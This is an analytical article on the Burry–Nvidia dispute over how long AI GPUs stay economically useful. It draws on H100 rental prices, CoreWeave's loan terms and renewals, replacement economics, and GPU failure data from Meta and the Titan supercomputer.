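Nvidia first responded when it reported results in November 2025. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said that Nvidia's hardware lasts and stays efficient because of CUDA, the company's software for programming GPUs, according to *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025). Better software can make an installed chip do more work. According to Oninvest, Burry replied that customers' use of old chips does not lengthen the chips' useful life, and that Nvidia was confusing physical use with economic value.

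According to *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia then told analysts in a memo that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years, based on how long they have actually used them, and that older chips such as the A100 still earn meaningful revenue. Burry called the memo disappointing. According to Briefly's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'*, he complained that Nvidia had defended the depreciation of its own equipment, which he had never questioned. He added that the survival of older chips was beside the point because he was worried about newer ones becoming obsolete between 2026 and 2028.

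His first complaint is only partly fair. Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* reproduces passages in which Nvidia acknowledged an allegation about its customers' depreciation schedules. His second complaint is stronger, because experience with A100s comes from a period of slower releases and scarce supply, and Blackwell chips had not been in service long enough for anyone to observe a four-year life.

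A company that uses six years when its own chips last four would report a third too little depreciation each year, even though both numbers fall within the range Nvidia defends. In the calculation above, a correct life of four years produces half the understatement that a life of three years does.

The disagreement over use and profit arises partly because a GPU can be worth running even when its income doesn't cover its depreciation. Suppose a $36,000 GPU is depreciated evenly over six years, at $6,000 a year. If it brings in $1,000 after running costs in its sixth year, the owner is better off keeping it on but will report a $5,000 loss. Nvidia would be right that the chip had a six-year useful life, and Burry would be right that its use did not make it profitable that year. The accounting mistake would be spreading the cost evenly when most of the income came early.

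Several analysts on different sides accept that last point. MBI Deep Dives argues that Burry has too little evidence on useful lives but concedes that straight-line depreciation inflates current profits, because GPUs earn far more in their first few years than later. Zeoli also thinks hyperscaler margins look too high for this reason, not because a six-year useful life is too long. Friedman expects GPUs to stay useful after they are retired from training, but not until the end of current depreciation schedules. Rajgopal says a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn too little on it to justify the purchase.

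### What Nadella and Huang said about older chips

Both sides quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In a November 2025 interview, published as Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he said a coming Nvidia system would need very different power and cooling, so "you kind of don't want to just build all to one spec". He preferred to add capacity over time. Friedman quotes another remark, in which Nadella said he had not wanted to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation".

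Burry took Nadella's comments as a sign that Microsoft's six-year schedule was fiction. MBI Deep Dives reads them as ordinary caution about buying too much of one generation, an interpretation that better fits the discussion of power and cooling. A company can expect to earn money from a chip for six years and still regret having no room for its successor. Nadella acknowledged a drawback of owning old chips but did not estimate how long they last. According to Rajgopal, he said at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

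The critics' favourite remark comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, who joked at the company's GTC conference in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". He added that Hopper chips would be fine in some circumstances, but not many. Huang was promoting Blackwell to potential buyers, so he had reason to exaggerate. His prediction has not held so far. CoreWeave's customer renewed its H100s within months, and Duprey notes that Nvidia was still shipping Hopper parts in 2026.

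### The dispute in 2026

During 2026 Burry focused more on demand for AI. In January he explained his bet against Nvidia by saying the company might sell about $400 billion of chips that year while spending on AI applications came to less than $100 billion, according to Benzinga. In May he published an essay arguing that demand for AI infrastructure may be temporary, which Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns Nvidia's AI demand may be temporary* describes as his most specific attack on the trade. Falling demand would also support his depreciation argument, because rents can drop below running costs even when newer chips are only slightly better.

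Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang*, reported in November that Burry was still concerned about how Nvidia's customers account for the cost of their chips. Duprey and Rajgopal both still gave his estimate as $176 billion that month, a year after he first published it.

Kress told analysts in August 2026 that Nvidia's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". She expected supply to remain a constraint until at least the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year, Duprey reports. Burry had already given a reason to discount such statements. In an essay quoted by MBI Deep Dives, he recalled that shortages were common in 2000 and that the network equipment maker Cisco was still reporting no slowdown months after the stock market had peaked.

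Nvidia's 2028 financial year ends in January 2028, so if Kress is right, the shortage will last through most of the period in which Burry expected newer chips to become obsolete. Duprey thinks Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older GPUs.

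## What rental prices, lenders and hardware records show

Rental prices provide evidence on the dispute that doesn't depend on CoreWeave's account of its contracts. The longest public record of H100 rental prices is on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page, which gives two measures. One shows the middle half of the one-year contract prices reported in a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The other is a composite of prices across the cloud market that weights hyperscalers more heavily than neoclouds.

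| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
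| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | – |

One-year rental prices fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, then recovered about half of that loss over the next six months. The decline since early 2023 was therefore about 21% a year if measured to October 2025, but only about 8% a year if measured to April 2026.

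The composite index showed none of the recovery. According to SemiAnalysis, providers usually set an on-demand price and keep it until their GPUs are either idle or fully booked. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, so nobody could rent one at the steady price. The firm attributes the shortage to demand for AI agents and generated video, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive and led some operators to postpone them. Those servers may still arrive, so part of the rise in rental prices could be temporary.

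Early buyers could recover their money quickly at these prices. Suppose an owner paid $50,000 for an H100 and its share of the server and network, and put it into service in April 2023. If the chip was never idle, rented on one-year contracts at the midpoint price and cost $0.60 an hour to run, the first three contracts would have brought in about $49,000 after running costs. The owner would have recovered the $50,000, before interest, about a month into the fourth year. At the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, recovering it would have taken more than five years.

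### Nvidia's figures and the later indexes

Colette Kress of Nvidia told analysts in May 2026 that H100 rents had risen 20% since January and A100 cloud prices nearly 15%, according to Parameter. Nvidia has an interest in such figures, because customers will pay more for new chips if they expect old ones to keep earning money. It had also invested $2 billion in each of CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud. Still, the H100 figure is lower than the 35% rise in SemiAnalysis' one-year price between January and April, and Nebius had raised its own on-demand H100 price from $2.95 to $3.85. The A100 figure has less outside support.

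Kress added that customers were earning profitable revenue "beyond the depreciable life of their GPUs". No H100 had been in service for five years by then. For owners who depreciate their GPUs over six years, the remark can apply only to the earliest A100s or to older models.

Later measures of the H100 rental price disagree. An index from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, when it was about half the price of a B200, a Blackwell chip (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). But the same index had spiked to about $3.20 in the spring and fallen to $2.63 by late May, while a rival index from Silicon Data rose gradually to $2.64, according to the reference guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. A 20% swing in one index may therefore reflect which providers it samples more than a change in the market. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100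 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put neocloud transactions at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53.

On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Doubling was the highest case, and she may have chosen it for effect. The market for newer chips was weakening at about the same time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by almost 30% and that Anthropic was handing back chips. If Blackwell rents stay down, H100 rents will probably fall too, since customers can move work from one to the other.

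### How a renewal can hold its price in a falling market

CoreWeave's customer renewed within 5% of its original price in the third quarter of 2025, when the composite index was less than half its late-2023 level. Both can be true because a customer renting 10,000 GPUs for several years would originally have paid far less than $6.62 an hour.

The discount for a long commitment can be very large. *Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares recent annual prices per megawatt of computing equipment. CoreWeave charged about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, and the neocloud IREN charged more than $20 million on three-year contracts. Prices on five-year contracts ranged from $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The chips, dates and customers all differ, so length explains only part of the gap. In one of CoreWeave's A100 renewals, the customer signed for three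 years at a typical one-year price, so the longer commitment brought no discount.

According to SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contracts averaged about $1.78 in the third quarter of 2025. If the customer renewed at that price, and it was 95% of the original, the original price was about $1.87, or 39% below the one-year price of early 2023. That is a large discount, but a big customer signing for several years might have received it.

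Other providers had similar experiences to CoreWeave's. SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026 that some customers were renewing H100s at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. One-year prices had recovered by then, but only to between $2.00 and $2.70, compared with $2.50 to $3.40 when those customers first signed. Customers who originally paid $2.50 to $2.70 could renew at the old price and stay within the market range. Those who renewed at a higher rate were paying above that range and must have had some reason to do so.

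One reason is that a large cluster is a different product from a single GPU. A company training a big model needs thousands of chips joined by a fast network, which it cannot assemble by renting cards one at a time. SemiAnalysis struggled to find even 64 connected H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had sold out. AI companies were also renewing their existing clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

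*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the lower and upper limits on the price of a renewal. An operator will accept any rent above running costs rather than leave a powered rack idle, and a customer that can build its own data centres will pay no more than what the same computing would cost it to produce. Microsoft, which supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, can certainly build its own. Between those limits, the price depends on how urgently each side needs the deal, so the price of one renewal is weak evidence about the price of the next.

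### When to switch off or replace an old GPU

An owner with spare power and space should keep an old GPU until its rent falls below its running costs. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, according to the GPU rental company Spheron (2026), or about 1.4 kilowatts with supporting equipment and cooling. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour. Cape Fear Advisors puts IREN's data-centre buildings at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, which adds about 16 cents an hour when spread over 15 years. An allowance of 30 cents for repairs, staff and financing the building brings the total to 60 cents an hour.

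At October's transaction price of $2.74, an H100 earns $2.14 an hour after running costs. Its rent would have to fall by 78% before the owner should switch it off. That would take a little over four years if rents fell by 30% a year, and nearly seven if they fell by 20%.

Many owners have no spare power and must remove old chips to install new ones. One megawatt supports about 714 H100s, which earn $17.1 million a year at $2.74 an hour each and $10.6 million at the October 2025 price of $1.70. New servers for IREN's contract with Microsoft cost about $29 million per megawatt. Old and new chips that use the same power cost roughly the same to run, so replacement pays only if the extra rent recovers the $29 million.

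| Yearly rent from new chips, per megawatt | Time to recover $29m if H100s earn $2.74 | Time to recover $29m if H100s earn $1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| $9.7m (IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft) | Never | Never |
| $20m (IREN's recent three-year contracts) | 10 years | 3.1 years |
| $25m (the price IREN was discussing) | 3.7 years | 2.0 years |
| $40m (CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months) | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

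An owner who could sign a three-year contract at $20 million should keep H100s that earn $2.74. The same owner would recover the cost of replacing them within the contract once their rent fell to about $1.65. In a full data centre, then, an H100's economic life could end at $1.65 an hour, long before its rent reached $0.60. (The calculation ignores interest and idle time. It also slightly understates the H100s' income, since the 1.4 kilowatts include cooling and IREN's megawatts do not.)

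Scarce power can favor either keeping or replacing old chips, because it raises both the rent they earn and what new chips could earn in their place. The strong case for replacement in the $40 million row depends on the owner signing several contracts in a row at that price, since each lasts only a few months.

### What lenders assume

CoreWeave finances most of its GPUs with delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which let it borrow in stages as it installs equipment. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) sets the terms of the $3.1 billion DDTL 5.0 loan. The agreement defines depreciation on the equipment as straight-line over six years, with no deduction for resale value.

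This clause supports a six-year life less strongly than Cape Fear Advisors suggests. Cape Fear presents it as a term that the lenders negotiated, which would make it an outside endorsement, but CoreWeave calculates the figure itself, under standard accounting rules and by its ordinary practices, so the clause largely repeats the company's own schedule. The calculation is cautious about the sixth year because it leaves out resale value, but straight-line depreciation does not extend that caution to the early years.

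The lenders protect themselves by advancing only 71.42% of the capital spending, plus fees, and by taking customer contracts as security. If CoreWeave repaid the loan evenly over its term of about five and a half years, after three years it would owe about 32% of the equipment's cost, while the book value would be 50% of cost. The lenders could therefore accept these terms even if they expected GPUs to lose value much faster than CoreWeave's accounts assume.

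Cape Fear Advisors points out that CoreWeave's credit agreements also bar it from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. A lender that relies on rental income has good reason to prevent such sales. The restriction means that few complete racks reach the second-hand market. Individual cards do trade, and Spheron writes that H100 resale prices have softened as Blackwell supply grows but still hold up better than prices for most business hardware. It gives no figures, and the price of a single card would be a poor guide to the value of a working cluster.

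The interest rates are better evidence about customers than about chips. The table uses figures from Lockwood, who tracks CoreWeave's debt. SOFR, a benchmark interest rate, was around 4% in September 2026.

| Loan (2026) | Amount | Interest rate | Due | Contracts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.0 | $8.5bn | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | One customer, reportedly Meta |
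| DDTL 5.0 | $3.1bn | SOFR + 4.5% | November 2031 | Two customers without investment-grade ratings |
| DDTL 5.5 | $2.6bn | SOFR + 5.5% | September 2031 | Shorter contracts |

Lenders also vary how much they advance. Cape Fear Advisors (*CoreWeave*, 2026) reports that an earlier loan covered 90% of the cost for one class of contract, reportedly with Microsoft, and 75% for another, reportedly with OpenAI. In December 2026 CoreWeave set terms on a further six-year loan of $4.3 billion for its Meta contract, according to EconoTimes (*CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026). The company had said it expected that loan to cover more than 90% of the spending at a yield of 7% to 7.5%.

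Of these loans, DDTL 5.5 is the most informative about older GPUs. It runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three, so the lenders depend on income from later contracts. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that CoreWeave may renew the contracts or give the capacity to other customers, subject to conditions. CoreWeave presented the loan as evidence of lenders' "willingness to underwrite renewal risk".

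The lenders charged for that risk with a margin one percentage point above that of DDTL 5.0. They also limited it, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), by lending 70% of the GPUs' cost and taking CoreWeave's own guarantee, which gives them a claim on the whole company if the chips earn too little.

A rough calculation shows how much income the lenders need in the loan's last two years. If CoreWeave repays the loan evenly, it will still owe 28% of the equipment's cost after three years. On IREN's figure of $29 million per megawatt, that is $8.1 million, or $4.1 million a year over the last two years. Interest of about $0.8 million and running costs of about $3.8 million bring the fourth-year total to roughly $8.6 million. If the first contract paid $20 million per megawatt a year, rent could fall by 57% and still cover that total. DDTL 5.5 is therefore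 good evidence that lenders expect GPUs to keep earning income into a fifth year, but they did not need to believe that rents would stay at 95% of their original level.

### How often GPUs fail

A GPU can earn rent only while it works. *The depreciation clock CoreWeave’s bulls aren’t running*, by electroneconomics, quotes a former CoreWeave engineer who estimates that repeated heating and cooling limit a GPU's life to three to five years, perhaps nearer three under constant heavy use. This is one person's judgement, not a measured failure rate.

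Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. That is about 246 faults, an annual rate of about one for every ten GPUs.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s between them. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the smaller one 2.3, or about 2.4 and 0.9 failures a year for each eight-GPU server. These counts include faults in the network and other parts as well as in GPUs. Both clusters used the same model of chip, so the nearly threefold difference must come from something else, such as how the operators ran the clusters or what work the clusters did.

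Most of these failures cannot have been permanent, or the larger cluster would have lost its servers within months. Technicians can often return a GPU to service by resetting it, reseating it or replacing a cable, and an H100 can substitute spare memory for some faulty memory. Such repairs cost money and interrupt the customer's work, but the chip remains usable.

How many GPUs survive six years depends heavily on the share of faults that are permanent. If every GPU fault in Meta's H100 training run had destroyed a chip, and the rate stayed the same, only 53% of the GPUs would survive six years. Meta did not report how many GPUs it scrapped, but assuming one fault in five destroyed a chip, 89% would survive. That loss of about 2% a year would matter far less to an owner than rents falling by 20% a year.

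The best record of GPUs over a full six years of service comes from Titan, an older US government supercomputer. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined service from its 18,688 GPUs. Titan worked productively for six years, but its GPUs needed three rounds of rework, including one on their circuit boards, and their reliability depended strongly on cooling. A large fleet can therefore last as long as CoreWeave's schedule assumes, though perhaps only with costly repairs. However, Titan's GPUs used much less power than an H100, and no H100 will reach six years of service before 2028.
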